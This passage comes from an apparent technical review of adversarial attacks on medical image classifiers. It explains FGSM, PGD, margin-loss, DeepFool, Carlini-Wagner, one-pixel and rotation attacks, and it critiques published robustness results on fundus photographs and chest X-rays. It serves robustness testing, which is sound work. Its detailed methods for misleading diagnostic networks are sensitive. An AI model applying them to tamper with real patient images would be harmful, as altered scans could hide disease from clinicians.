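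With restarts, the tester runs the whole attack several times from different random starts and counts the image as misclassified if any run succeeds. Suppose one start in five leads to an error for an image. A single run would miss the error 80% of the time, but ten independent runs would all miss it only 11% of the time. Averaging the success rates of the ten runs would understate the classifier's vulnerability, since an attacker needs only one altered image that causes an error.

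### Stopping early or carrying on

An attacker can stop at the first misclassification or use all the planned steps. At a fixed limit, both choices give the same success rate, provided that an attacker who continues keeps the best image found so far. This is necessary because the loss doesn't rise at every step, so an image that the network misclassifies at step 12 may be classified correctly again at step 20.

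Stopping early saves computation, because many images are misclassified after the first step. Running all twenty steps on each of the 10,644 fundus photographs in Ma and colleagues' test set would take 212,880 gradient computations. Stopping early also tends to produce a smaller perturbation, though not the smallest possible one.

The drawback is that the image ends up close to the boundary between two predictions. In the linear example, a change of 0.7 grey levels lowers the probability of the correct class to 0.47, just below the threshold of 0.5. If the correct class is "referable" and the clinic later lowers its threshold to 0.4, the classifier is right again. It would still be wrong after the full step of one grey level, which lowers the probability to 0.13. Rounding or compression can also undo a change that barely succeeds.

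Finlayson and colleagues kept raising the loss well after the networks had misclassified an image. After their PGD attack, the fundus and chest X-ray networks had an accuracy of 0% and an average confidence of 100.0%. On unaltered images, average confidence had been 90.4% for the fundus network and 96.1% for the chest X-ray network. Confidence therefore doesn't indicate whether someone has attacked an image.

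### When the cross-entropy gradient disappears

Cross-entropy has a weakness as something to maximise. For two classes, its input gradient is

$$\nabla_x \ell = (1-p_y)\,(\nabla_x z_{\text{other}} - \nabla_x z_y)$$

where $p_y$ is the probability of the correct class and the $z$ terms are the scores. The bracket holds the useful information, namely which pixel changes help the wrong class against the correct one. The factor in front of it shrinks as the network becomes more confident. With a score gap of 4 it is 0.018, and with a gap of 20 it is about 0.000000002.

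A smaller gradient alone doesn't weaken FGSM or PGD, since they use only its sign. But 32-bit arithmetic rounds 0.99999999 to 1, so once the gap exceeds about 17, the software may compute $1-p_y$ as exactly zero. The gradient's sign is then also zero, so the attack leaves the pixels unchanged.

A developer could make a cross-entropy attack fail by accident. Multiplying all of a network's scores by 10 changes none of its predictions, but it widens a gap of 4 between two scores to 40. The gradient may then vanish, and the attack could make the network look robust when it has only become more confident.

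A margin loss avoids the problem by working with the scores directly. The version that Ma and colleagues use is

$$f(x) = \max\Big(z_y(x) - \max_{k\neq y} z_k(x),\; -\kappa\Big)$$

and the attacker lowers it. The first part is the lead of the correct class over its closest rival. In the linear example this lead is 4, and its gradient is 0.01 or −0.01 for every pixel, however confident the classifier is. The constant κ sets when to stop. At κ = 0 the gradient disappears as soon as the wrong class takes the lead, while a larger κ keeps the attack going until the wrong class leads by that amount.

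When a chest X-ray classifier scores 14 findings separately, there is no single competing class, so the attacker can instead push the score of one finding, such as effusion, directly towards the other side of its threshold.

Ma and colleagues call their margin attack "CW", after Carlini and Wagner, but it takes PGD steps within a fixed L∞ limit. Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack looks for the smallest change that causes a misclassification, so success rates for the two attacks are not comparable.

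With only two classes, the formulas above imply that raising cross-entropy and lowering the margin push every pixel in the same direction, unless rounding interferes or the margin attack has reached κ. PGD should then do about equally well with either. With three or more classes, the directions can differ because cross-entropy weights every wrong class by its probability, while the margin uses only the wrong class with the highest score. Which will work better is hard to predict, so a careful tester runs both and counts an image as misclassified if either succeeds.

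### The early results on fundus photographs and chest X-rays

Finlayson and colleagues ran 20 steps of PGD with ε = 0.02 against their ResNet-50 networks, with full access to the parameters. Accuracy fell from 91.0% to 0% on fundus photographs and from 94.9% to 0% on chest X-rays. The AUROC was 0.000 for both, so each network ranked every diseased image below every healthy one.

The paper's formula uses ε for both the step size and the limit. Read literally, this means each step could move a pixel value from the original to the edge of the limit, which makes the search coarse. That evidently didn't matter here, but a result of 0% at a single limit doesn't show how much smaller the change could have been.

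Ma and colleagues varied the limit from 0.2/255 to 5/255 on fine-tuned ResNet-50 networks, with full access to the networks. At 1/255, FGSM reduced accuracy from 91.03% to 1.15% on fundus photographs and from 93.99% to 1.90% on chest X-rays. About 120 of the 10,644 fundus photographs and about 160 of the 8,383 X-rays were therefore still classified correctly. PGD and BIM, which take repeated steps, found successful changes for these images too and reduced accuracy to 0% on both sets.

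At that limit, the attacks are too strong for the methods' results to differ much. The results at 0.3/255 are more informative, and Ma and colleagues report them for three chest X-ray tasks. The first task has two classes, pneumothorax and no finding. The second adds mass, and the third adds both mass and nodule.

| Accuracy at ε = 0.3/255 | Two classes | Three classes | Four classes |
|---|---|---|---|
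| No attack | 93.99% | 90.01% | 84.26% |
| FGSM | 16.26% | 10.07% | 3.01% |
| BIM | 1.60% | 0.72% | 0.19% |
| PGD | 0.56% | 0.30% | 0.08% |
| Margin loss ("CW") | 0.49% | 1.84% | 0.17% |

*Figures from Ma and colleagues.*

The gap between one step and many is much wider here. On the two-class task FGSM left 16.26% and PGD 0.56%. BIM came between them, perhaps because its steps were only just large enough to reach the limit, though it also lacked the random start. The two losses did almost equally well with two classes, as the formula predicts. With three classes the margin loss left six times as much accuracy as PGD with cross-entropy, so it isn't always the stronger choice. (As noted earlier, saving to an 8-bit file would usually erase changes this small.)

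Ma and colleagues conclude that networks with more classes are more vulnerable. Clean accuracy also falls as classes are added, from 93.99% to 84.26%, so part of the fall in robust accuracy has nothing to do with the attack. Dividing by clean accuracy removes that part. FGSM then turned 83% of the correct predictions into errors with two classes, 89% with three and 96% with four, so the trend remains. (Ghamizi and colleagues later describe it in reverse, but the table is clear about the direction.)

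The cause is less certain. The comparison rests on only three networks, one for each task. A lung nodule is also roughly a small mass, and adding a class that closely resembles an existing one would leave many images near the boundary between the two, whatever the total number of classes. *How Good is my Histopathology Vision-Language Foundation Model?* (2025) similarly reports that, on microscope images of tissue, FGSM reduced accuracy more for tasks with more classes, but those tasks, such as telling cancer subtypes apart, may simply be harder.

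### When FGSM succeeds and PGD fails

PGD did better than FGSM in all of Ma and colleagues' chest X-ray tests, but FGSM can succeed on individual images where PGD fails. *Stabilized Medical Image Attacks* (Qi, Gong and colleagues, 2021) shows a fundus photograph that a network correctly graded as having no retinopathy. The network graded it as having mild retinopathy after the FGSM attack, but still as having none after PGD.

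A simplified example shows how this can happen. As an image moves away from the original, a two-class network's loss climbs to 0.5, dips, and then climbs to 1.2 at the edge of the limit. The prediction changes when the loss passes 0.69, its value when the network gives the correct class a probability of one half. One large step reaches the edge and changes the prediction, but small steps climb to the first peak and then move back and forth around it because the gradient changes sign there. An unlucky random start can also lead PGD to a peak too low to change the prediction.

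Qi and colleagues blame this kind of local peak, along with update directions that keep changing. They add a second term to the loss that favors perturbations for which the network gives similar predictions when the perturbation is smoothed. This steers the search away from narrow peaks. On APTOS-2019, a set of 3,662 fundus photographs with five grades, their attack reduced accuracy from 81.3% to 57.4%, while PGD reduced it to 67.5%.

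The result on this photograph is less surprising than it looks. It comes from a single image, and over the whole APTOS set PGD was slightly stronger than FGSM, leaving accuracy at 67.5% rather than 69.4%. On 11,000 Kaggle photographs, PGD left 56.9% and FGSM 58.9%. The "FGSM" in these experiments was also probably not a one-step attack. Qi and colleagues stopped all the methods at the tenth iteration, and their FGSM results are identical to those of their own iterated attack without the second term. The comparison is therefore closer to BIM against PGD, two searches that took different paths.

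Unstable directions also can't fully explain the weak results. On APTOS, 90% of successive perturbations already pointed broadly the same way without the second term, and 95% did with it. The limit may matter more. For fundus images it is apparently 0.00005, about a hundredth of a grey level if pixels run from 0 to 1. A limit that small would explain why PGD failed on two-thirds of the photographs but on hardly any in Ma and colleagues' tests.

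A more recent comparison has the same pattern across whole test sets. *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* tested three networks on two chest tasks, and FGSM lowered the AUROC more than PGD did in three of the six cases. For a ResNet that detects atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue), the AUROC was 0.756 without an attack, 0.733 after FGSM and 0.745 after PGD. A drop of only 0.011 almost certainly means that this white-box PGD attack was faulty or had a tiny limit, because the same kind of attack lowered the AUROC to 0.000 in Finlayson and colleagues' tests.

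FGSM also changed the images much more than PGD did. Structural similarity, which is 1 for identical images, averaged 0.52 after FGSM and 0.81 after PGD. FGSM changes every pixel by the full limit unless the pixel's valid range prevents it, while PGD may not, especially if its steps are too few or too small, which may explain the difference. Despite making larger changes, FGSM did better than PGD in only half of the comparisons.

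If FGSM misleads a network on an image and PGD doesn't at the same limit, the PGD run was too weak for that image. The tester can add restarts, use more steps or try a different step size. The tester can also include the FGSM image among the starting points and keep the best result, so that PGD can't do worse than FGSM.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Finlayson and colleagues and Ma and colleagues got their results with a 50-layer network design from 2015. Newer undefended networks have done no better against strong attacks. In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) trained convolutional networks from scratch on five collections from MedMNIST, a set of small medical images that includes chest X-rays labelled for pneumonia. They attacked the networks at 4/255 with AutoAttack, a fixed series of attacks that uses more than one loss.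 Accuracy fell to 0.04% or less in every case.

Their images were only 32 by 32 pixels, with about a fiftieth as many values as a 224 by 224 photograph. In a linear classifier with weights of a given size, the effect of a sign step grows with the number of inputs. Having fewer inputs evidently wasn't enough to protect these networks, but the result is weaker evidence of how large a perturbation a full-sized X-ray classifier could withstand.

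A one-step attack can make a network look safer than it is. In *Adversarial Fragility and Language Vulnerability in Clinical AI*, Gabriel and Yusuf (2026) fine-tuned DenseNet121, a 121-layer network, to classify chest X-rays as COVID-19, other pneumonia or normal. A one-step attack at ε = 0.021 reduced accuracy on 150 images from 89.3% to 62.0%. At ε = 0.043, accuracy rose to 64.0%, although they write that it declined steadily.

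The increase is only three images, but a perfect attack could never produce it, because every image allowed at the smaller limit is also allowed at the larger one. The step must have overshot on some X-rays. At ε = 0.3, accuracy was 34.7%, about what guessing gives with three classes. An effective attack would have pushed accuracy far below that, as Finlayson and colleagues' did, so the large step seems to have mostly damaged the images.

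The pixel scale is uncertain here as well. Gabriel and Yusuf treat the limit of 0.021 as 2.1% of the full intensity range, or about 5.5 grey levels. But they rescaled the images by the ImageNet statistics, and if the attack was applied to the rescaled values, the limit was only about 1.2 grey levels.

Many newer classifiers are vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and learn how the patches relate. *Extending ZACH-ViT to Robust Medical Imaging* (2026) compared a compact vision transformer, ZACH-ViT, with several other designs on MedMNIST collections. All lost accuracy sharply under both FGSM and PGD. ZACH-ViT had the best average rank under FGSM, but another design, ABMIL, was best under PGD.

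A much larger comparison gives weaker evidence. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, Curl, Ampomah and colleagues (2026) attacked three vision transformers and four convolutional networks on datasets including CheXpert and RetinaMNIST. RetinaMNIST is a set of small fundus photographs, though their table lists it as OCT, a different kind of eye scan. White-box attacks on the transformers succeeded at least 99.5% of the time.

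Curl and colleagues used networks trained on ImageNet without fine-tuning them on medical images. A network that has never learned to grade retinopathy will get most photographs wrong even without an attack, and their success rate counts every image misclassified after the attack, including those the network already got wrong. The rate barely changed as the limit rose from 2/255 to 32/255. Curl and colleagues interpret this to mean that success depends little on the size of the perturbation. A simpler explanation is that the networks made most of these errors before the attack.

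None of these experiments tests a network first trained on a very large collection of retinal photographs or chest X-rays, such as RETFound, a vision transformer for retinal images. The closest result concerns vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words. *SafeMed-R1* (2025) tested medical vision-language models on eight types of image, including X-rays and fundus photographs. PGD reduced the overall accuracy of models with ordinary fine-tuning to about 25% or 26%.

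That is a severe loss, but PGD reduced the ResNet-50 classifiers' accuracy further, to 0%. Guessing would also score a quarter if every question had four possible answers. The attack may have destroyed the useful information in the images without steering the models to a wrong answer each time, in which case a stronger attack could reduce accuracy further. HuatuoGPT-Vision, an existing medical model in the same comparison, scored 41.5% on X-rays and 51.4% on fundus photographs under PGD. Those figures don't show that it is more robust, because the share of correct answers lost to an attack depends on how many were correct before it.

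## Finding the smallest change that still misleads

When PGD misleads a classifier at a limit of one grey level, the result doesn't show whether a tenth of a grey level would have been enough. A minimum-perturbation attack instead searches for the smallest perturbation that causes a misclassification.

$$\min_{\delta} \|\delta\| \quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x+\delta) \neq y$$

Here $f$ is the classifier, $x$ the image, $y$ its correct label and $\delta$ the perturbation. As before, every pixel must stay within the range an image file can hold.

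Each image has its own distance to error, which is the size of the smallest change that misleads the classifier. Suppose four fundus photographs have distances of 0.2, 0.6, 0.9 and 3 grey levels. Robust accuracy is 75% at a limit of half a grey level and 25% at a limit of one. The same distances give robust accuracy at every other limit, and they show that the fourth photograph is much harder to attack than the rest.

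*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) defines a classifier's robustness at an image as the size of the smallest change that alters its prediction, whether or not that prediction was right. If the classifier has misgraded a photograph, the attack may therefore correct the grade. A tester should leave misgraded photographs out or give them a distance of zero.

### Two inputs, three answers

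The smallest change that misleads a classifier depends on the norm used to measure it, as an example with only two inputs shows. The classifier's score is $3x_1 + x_2$ plus a constant, and a positive score means "referable". The image scores 2, so the attacker has to lower the score by slightly more than 2.

| What the attacker minimises | Change to the two inputs | Size | General formula |
|---|---|---|---|
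| L∞ norm | −0.5, −0.5 | 0.5 | score ÷ sum of absolute weights |
| L2 norm | −0.6, −0.2 | 0.63 | score ÷ Euclidean length of the weights |
| Change to a single input | −0.67, 0 | 0.67 | score ÷ largest absolute weight |

Under L∞, moving the second input as far as the first doesn't make the change any larger, so both move by the same amount. The L2 solution moves at a right angle to the boundary, so the first input moves three times as far as the second because its weight is three times as large. If only one input may move, it should be the first, since the second would have to move by 2, three times as far.

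Each change is the smallest only in its own norm. The change that minimizes the L∞ norm has an L2 norm of 0.71, and the one that minimizes the L2 norm has an L∞ norm of 0.6.

The linear classifier in the previous section has 150,528 weights of ±0.01 and a score gap of 4. For this classifier, the L∞ formula gives the same 0.68 grey levels as before, and the L2 formula gives 1.03 (with pixel values from 0 to 1). Changing a single value can't mislead the classifier, because that value would have to move by 400 and can move by at most 1. The attacker would need to move at least 400 values across their full range.

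### Szegedy and colleagues' penalty method

A neural network has no such formula, and the condition that the prediction must change is awkward for a gradient-based search. Szegedy and colleagues replaced the condition with a penalty. They chose a wrong label $l$ and minimised

$$c\,|\delta| + \text{loss}(x+\delta,\, l)$$

The first term favours a small change and the second favours the wrong label, while the constant $c$ sets the balance between them. The method goes as follows:

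1. Pick a value of $c$ and minimise the sum with L-BFGS, a standard optimisation routine that uses successive gradients to estimate how the function curves.
2. Check whether the network now gives the wrong label.
3. If it does, raise $c$ to make size matter more. If it doesn't, lower $c$.
4. Repeat, and keep the smallest perturbation that worked.

Szegedy and colleagues write that they look for the minimum $c$, but in their formula a smaller $c$ allows a larger change. The useful value is therefore the largest $c$ for which the change still misleads the classifier.

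The altered photographs that AlexNet labelled "ostrich" had a reported average distortion of 0.0065. If pixel values ran from 0 to 1, that is a typical change of about 1.7 grey levels per value on a 0 to 255 scale. The method would find the smallest possible distortion if the loss were convex, with a single valley, but a neural network's loss generally isn't.

### DeepFool

DeepFool treats the network as linear, takes the step given by the L2 formula, and repeats this from the new point until the prediction changes. Suppose the score for the earlier two-input image is now curved, with a value of 2 and a gradient of (3, 1) at the starting point. The formula gives a first step of (−0.6, −0.2). At the new point the score is 0.5 instead of zero, and the gradient is (2, 1), so the formula gives a second step of (−0.2, −0.1). If that changes the prediction, the attack stops with a total change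 of (−0.8, −0.3), which has a length of 0.85.

With more than two classes, DeepFool estimates the distance to the boundary with each competing class at every step and moves toward the nearest one. The steps tend to end exactly on the boundary, so Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues multiply the final perturbation by 1.02 to cross it. An L∞ version replaces the L2 formula with its L∞ counterpart.

On a small digit classifier, DeepFool took 110 milliseconds per image and the penalty method took more than 4 seconds, and DeepFool's perturbations were slightly smaller. The difference in size was larger between DeepFool and FGSM, partly because of how the two were compared. On GoogLeNet, a classifier of everyday photographs, the average perturbation was 0.19% of the image's L2 length with DeepFool and 4.7% with FGSM. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues gave FGSM one limit for all images, large enough to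 mislead the network on 90% of them, so most images were changed more than they needed to be. They also measured size in L2, which FGSM isn't designed to keep small.

### The Carlini and Wagner L2 attack

In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner kept the penalty idea but changed what it penalises. For a chosen wrong class $t$, they minimise

$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c\cdot\max\Big(\max_{k\neq t} z_k(x+\delta) - z_t(x+\delta),\; -\kappa\Big)$$

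where the $z$ terms are the network's scores. With κ at zero, the second term is the lead of the strongest other class over $t$, and it reaches zero when $t$ catches up. The constant $c$ now multiplies the misclassification term, so the attacker wants the smallest value that works.

In the two-input case (still with κ at zero), the exact minimum at $c = 0.2$ is a change of (−0.3, −0.1), which only halves the score. At $c = 0.4$ it is (−0.6, −0.2), the true L2 answer, and any larger $c$ gives the same result. In a real network, however, larger values can make the search end at a needlessly distant point, because the early steps follow the fastest change in score and largely ignore distance. On handwritten digits, Carlini and Wagner found that the attack rarely worked with $c$ below 0.1, and that above 1 it always worked but produced larger changes.

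They therefore search for $c$ by bisection. In their comparison of methods, they used 20 rounds, each with 10,000 steps of Adam, a form of gradient descent that adapts its step sizes. That makes 200,000 gradient computations for one image, compared with 20 for a typical PGD run, although they report that fewer steps usually work nearly as well.

Carlini and Wagner also write each pixel value as $\tfrac12(\tanh w + 1)$ and search over $w$, which can take any value while the pixel stays between 0 and 1. They use scores rather than cross-entropy because the cross-entropy gradient is far larger near the boundary than at a confidently classified image, so no single $c$ suits the whole search. On the digits, the average distance to the easiest wrong class was 2.46 with cross-entropy and 1.94 with scores.

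*Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) points out that at κ = 0, any slight further change to the image may restore the original prediction. A larger κ makes the image more likely to keep misleading the classifier after such changes, but it also moves the image further from the original.

### Bisection around PGD

A tester who already has PGD can turn it into a minimum-perturbation attack. If PGD succeeds at 4 grey levels, the tester tries 2, then 1 if that works or 3 if it doesn't, and keeps halving the interval. Ten halvings narrow it to 0.004 grey levels and take 200 gradient computations if each run has 20 steps. The step size has to shrink along with the limit. If the tester will save the images as 8-bit files, only whole grey levels matter, and four runs are enough to search from 1 to 16.

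Bisection assumes that an attack that works at one limit also works at every larger one. Gabriel and Yusuf's one-step attack on chest X-rays worked at one limit but failed at a larger one, so the tester should keep the smallest successful perturbation from any run and measure its actual size, which may be smaller than the limit.

### Starting from an image the classifier gets wrong

All these methods start from the original image and need gradients. Some decision-based attacks, which use only the classifier's final label, start instead from an image that already gets the wrong label. In the attack that Brendel, Rauber and Bethge proposed in 2017, this can be any such image, for example another patient's healthy retina. The attacker blends it with the original until the label is about to change back, which produces something like a double exposure. The attacker then repeatedly combines a small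 random sideways step with a small step towards the original, and keeps each result that still gets the wrong label.

In the two-input case, an attacker might start with a change of (0, −4), which gives a score of −2. Moving straight back towards the original input reaches the boundary at (0, −2), a distance of 2. The attacker then tries a sideways move to (−0.3, −1.2) and keeps it, because the score is still negative and the distance is only 1.24. Enough such moves bring the distance close to the L2 minimum of 0.63. With 150,528 inputs, most random moves are nearly useless, so the attacker has to submit a great many images.

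### Why every distance is an upper bound

If an attack finds a misclassified image at a distance of 0.9 grey levels, the true minimum is 0.9 or less, because the attack may have missed a closer image. DeepFool moves toward the nearest boundary in a linear approximation, the penalty methods can stop at a local minimum, and every failure of PGD also affects bisection. Software settings can add to the problem. For example, the version of the Carlini and Wagner attack in *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018) stops when $c$ exceeds a preset maximum.

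An attack can greatly overestimate the distance to the nearest error. On Inception v3, a network for everyday photographs, DeepFool's average L2 distance was 0.91, but Carlini and Wagner found errors at an average of 0.32, so DeepFool alone would have overstated the distance nearly threefold. Such overestimates are most misleading when comparing classifiers, because a training method that only flattens the gradients weakens the attack and increases the measured distance, even if the nearest error is no farther away.

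To show that a change is the smallest that misleads a classifier, researchers must prove that no smaller change would. Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) did this in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* using formal verification, in which software proves statements about a network instead of testing it on samples. They proved that one defence, adversarial retraining, made the smallest misleading change 4.2 times as large. Such proofs require far more computation as networks grow, and none of the medical studies discussed here attempted one.

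### The 99% measure and the comparison with everyday photographs

The L∞ "CW" attack that Ma and colleagues used has a fixed limit and a margin loss, but Carlini and Wagner's own L∞ attack searches for the smallest change that misleads the classifier. Penalising the L∞ norm directly works badly because the penalty acts only on the largest change, so the change to one pixel value shrinks while the change to another grows. Carlini and Wagner instead penalise every change above a threshold, and lower the threshold by a tenth whenever all the changes are below it.

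Ma and colleagues measure difficulty for a whole test set, as the smallest ε at which most attacks (for example, more than 99%) succeed. If the attack were perfect, this would be roughly the 99th percentile of the smallest misleading change for each image. It therefore depends on the few images that are hardest to attack and doesn't measure how much a typical image must change.

The smallest change that misleads the classifier also depends on the attack. On the two-class chest task, with the same X-rays and the same network, PGD had already passed 99% at 0.3/255, BIM needed a larger limit, and FGSM still fell short at 1/255.

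Ma and colleagues conclude that medical images are much easier to attack than everyday photographs, because strong attacks succeeded with changes below 1/255, whereas they say everyday photographs often need more than 8/255. Dong and colleagues repeat the conclusion in their survey. But the 8/255 figure is for targeted attacks, and Ma and colleagues' attacks were untargeted. The two kinds of attack are equivalent with two classes but differ greatly with the thousand classes of ImageNet. Ma and colleagues took the figure from a graph by Kurakin and colleagues, apparently in *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016), which tested attacks on Inception v3.

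Carlini and Wagner attacked the same kind of network, using 1,000 ImageNet photographs it had classified correctly, and reported the average L∞ distance for different aims. Their "iterative gradient sign" attack is BIM with a search for the smallest ε.

| Aim of the attack | Iterative gradient sign | Carlini and Wagner L∞ |
|---|---|---|
| Any wrong class | 0.004 (1 grey level) | 0.004 (1 grey level) |
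| A wrong class chosen at random | 0.01 (2.6) | 0.006 (1.5) |
| The least likely class | 0.03 (7.7) | 0.01 (2.6) |

*Pixels run from 0 to 1. Iterative gradient sign succeeded on 98% to 100% of images, the other attack on all.*

The 8/255 figure matches the result for the hardest goal with the weaker attack. For the goal that Ma and colleagues tested, everyday photographs needed a change of about one grey level, so most of the eightfold gap comes from comparing different tasks.

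Some gap may remain. The table gives averages, and the limit that covers 99% of the photographs would be higher. Carlini and Wagner worked with whole grey levels, so they couldn't record a change smaller than one, while 0.3/255 was enough for the chest network. Settling this would require running the same untargeted attack on both kinds of image, with the same pixel scale and a fine search over ε.

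### Ten attacks on chest X-rays

The chest study by Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues included several of these methods. They attacked two networks, Inception-ResNet-v2 and NASNet-Large, on 200 X-rays, 93 with disease and 107 without. They tested two versions of each network that differ in pooling, which shrinks a grid of values by keeping either the largest value or the average of each group. For every attack, the software searched for the smallest strength that changed the prediction.

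| Attack, with full access | Accuracy across the four networks |
|---|---|
| None | 0.70–0.73 |
| FGSM, PGD, BIM, DeepFool, L-BFGS | 0.00–0.01 |
| Gaussian blur | 0.03–0.06 |
| Contrast reduction | 0.10–0.41 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.14–0.48 |
| Local search for sensitive pixels | 0.32–0.72 |
| Single pixel | 0.70–0.73 |

Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues call the decision-based attacks (the blur, contrast and noise rows) "almost unsuccessful". That description doesn't fit the numbers, because blur changed nearly every correct prediction. They may have been referring to visibility, since they could easily see the changes in most of the blurred, faded and noisy images but could hardly see the gradient-based changes.

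The zeros in the table mean less than they seem to, because a gradient attack with no cap on size can keep increasing the perturbation and will nearly always mislead the classifier eventually. The size of each perturbation would be more informative, but the study doesn't report it.

After successful attacks on diseased X-rays, the networks' confidence in their wrong answers was only about 0.50 to 0.55. Minimum-perturbation attacks should produce confidence this low because they stop at the decision boundary. Stopping there may also explain why the images worked less well on the other network, where the five gradient methods left accuracy at 0.43 to 0.59.

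The pooling result is less reliable. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues report that average pooling made NASNet-Large 18% stronger, and its accuracy under noise rose from 0.30 to 0.48, but the same change lowered the other network's accuracy under noise from 0.32 to 0.14.

### Changing one to three pixels

The single-pixel attack failed on all 200 X-rays. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues suggest that a greyscale pixel offers too little to change, but Tsai, Lin and Lee (2023) had more success with greyscale X-rays in *Adversarial Attacks on Medical Image Classification*, so the search method or the networks are more likely to be the cause.

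Tsai and colleagues shrank the images to 224 by 224 pixels and attacked mainly ResNet-50 networks. Their search method, differential evolution, needs only the classifier's confidence. It starts with 100 random candidates, each specifying a pixel's position and new grey value. To make a new candidate, it takes an existing one and adds half the difference between two others. Each new candidate replaces its parent if it misleads the classifier more, and the process runs for up to 100 generations.

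| X-ray set and direction | One pixel | Two pixels | Three pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two classes: normal to pneumonia | 64% | 66% | 70% |
| Two classes: pneumonia to normal | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Three classes: normal to disease | 21% | 23% | 22% |
| Three classes: pneumonia to normal | 4% | 5% | 4% |
| Three classes: COVID-19 to normal | 1.5% | 2% | 2.5% |

*Success rates for ResNet-50, from Tsai and colleagues.*

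The lopsided results in the two-class set probably reflect the network's tendency to overdiagnose pneumonia. Before any attack, it detected every pneumonia but also labelled 35% of the normal X-rays as pneumonia, so many of the other normal images must have been close to the decision boundary. A chest physician whom Tsai and colleagues interviewed thought that only changes from disease to normal were dangerous, because a false alarm leads to further tests. By that standard, the attack produced few dangerous changes in these two sets.

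On ChestX-ray14, one-pixel attacks succeeded on 85% to 95% of the images in each of five groups. But this network could report any of 14 findings, and Tsai and colleagues counted any change to the list as a success, even an extra finding alongside the correct one. They also trained the network without any normal X-rays, which makes the 95% success on normal images less surprising. More seriously, after the attacks the network reported no findings on 156 of the 400 diseased X-rays (39%).

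These rates are lower bounds. An attacker who may change three pixels could always settle for changing one, yet two of the rates in the table fall between two pixels and three, so the search must have missed some successes. One greyscale pixel is a rare case in which nobody has to rely on a search. There are only 224 × 224 × 256, or about 12.8 million, possible images, and a computer that classifies 1,000 a second could try them all in under four hours. (Tsai and colleagues' set of images did not include fundus photographs, where three colour values per pixel would make this impractical.)

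### Whether a small norm means an invisible change

A one-pixel attack has the smallest possible L0 norm, but the changed pixel may appear as a white dot on a dark lung. If the attacker has to alter the stored file, which is 1,024 pixels wide, the dot covers about 21 of its pixels.

Changes with the same L2 norm can also look different. Turning 20 black pixels white in the example fundus photograph has the same L2 norm as shifting every value by 0.02. Ma and colleagues justify L∞ by its consistency with human perception. Carlini and Wagner more cautiously write that no distance metric measures perceived similarity perfectly.

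Structural similarity tries to come closer to what people see. It compares small windows of the two images for average brightness ($\mu$), spread ($\sigma$) and shared pattern ($\sigma_{xx'}$, the covariance). For 8-bit images with the usual constants, the value for a window is

$$\frac{2\mu_x\mu_{x'}+6.5}{\mu_x^2+\mu_{x'}^2+6.5}\times\frac{2\sigma_{xx'}+58.5}{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_{x'}^2+58.5}$$

and the score for the image is the average over all windows. Consider three changes that all have an L∞ norm of 5 grey levels. Brightening a mid-grey window evenly by 5 gives 0.999. A random pattern of +5 and −5 gives 0.97 in a window with strong texture (a spread of 20 grey levels), but only 0.70 in a perfectly smooth one. This agrees with ordinary experience, since grain is easier to see on a plain background, and the norms can't tell the three apart.

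In the text-guided diffusion study of chest X-rays, a PGD attack reduced average similarity to 0.81 but barely lowered the AUROC. If the perturbation was unrelated to the image's own pattern, the formula implies a typical change of at least 3.7 grey levels. The attack was therefore probably weak because of a fault, not because the limit on the perturbation was tiny.

Average structural similarity is a poor measure of change when the diagnosis depends on a small feature. In a 224 by 224 photograph compared using windows 11 pixels wide, painting out a microaneurysm three pixels wide affects only 169 of the 45,796 windows. Even if similarity fell to zero in all 169, the average would still be 0.996. A tester should therefore report the lowest window score as well as the average. The tester should also view the saved image at the contrast a specialist would use, because stretching an X-ray's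 contrast fourfold turns a perturbation of one grey level into one of four.

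## Rotating and mirroring the image

A clinician who tilts a fundus photograph by ten degrees will still give it the same grade, but a classifier may not. An attacker can exploit this by choosing, for each image, the rotation, shift or reflection that raises the loss the most:

$$\max_{\theta,\,a,\,b,\,m}\; \ell(h(T(x;\theta,a,b,m)),\,y)$$

Here $T$ rotates the image $x$ by θ degrees about its centre, shifts it $a$ pixels across and $b$ pixels down, and mirrors it if $m$ is 1. As before, $h$ is the classifier, $\ell$ the loss and $y$ the correct label. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues defined the attack this way for rotations and shifts in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (2017), and tested it on handwritten digits and everyday photographs. Instead of ε, the tester sets a range for each value, such as −30 to 30 degrees for θ.

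Pixel norms don't help set the range of allowed rotations. Suppose a rib with a grey level of 200 borders lung with a grey level of 80. Shifting the X-ray by one pixel changes values along that edge by 120 grey levels, an L∞ norm of at least 0.47 on a 0 to 1 scale, although hardly anyone would notice the shift. An L∞ limit of five grey levels would rule out almost every rotation.

### Trying every option

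Software can compute how the loss changes with the angle, but a PGD-style search that follows this gradient works badly. Engstrom and colleagues compared three search methods on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, with rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to about a tenth of the image's width.

| Search | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No attack | 76.0% |
| 200 gradient steps | 63.1% |
| Worst of 10 random choices | 47.8% |
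| All 775 combinations in a grid | 31.4% |

Trying ten random combinations of angle and shift lowered accuracy more than 200 gradient steps did. The loss has many low peaks as the angle and shift vary, and the gradient search gets stuck on them. Engstrom and colleagues suspect that these peaks are such an obstacle because the search can adjust only three values (the angle and two shifts), compared with 150,528 in a pixel attack on a 224 by 224 photograph. Mirroring has no gradient, since an image is either mirrored or not.

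A search without shifts covers every whole-degree angle from −30 to 30. Trying each of these 61 angles with and without mirroring gives 122 versions of the image, including the original.

1. Make the 122 versions and run each through the classifier's normal preprocessing.
2. Record the prediction and the loss for each version.
3. If the classifier gets any version wrong, count the image as a failure and keep the wrong version with the highest loss.
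4. If it gets them all right, keep the version with the highest loss as the nearest miss.

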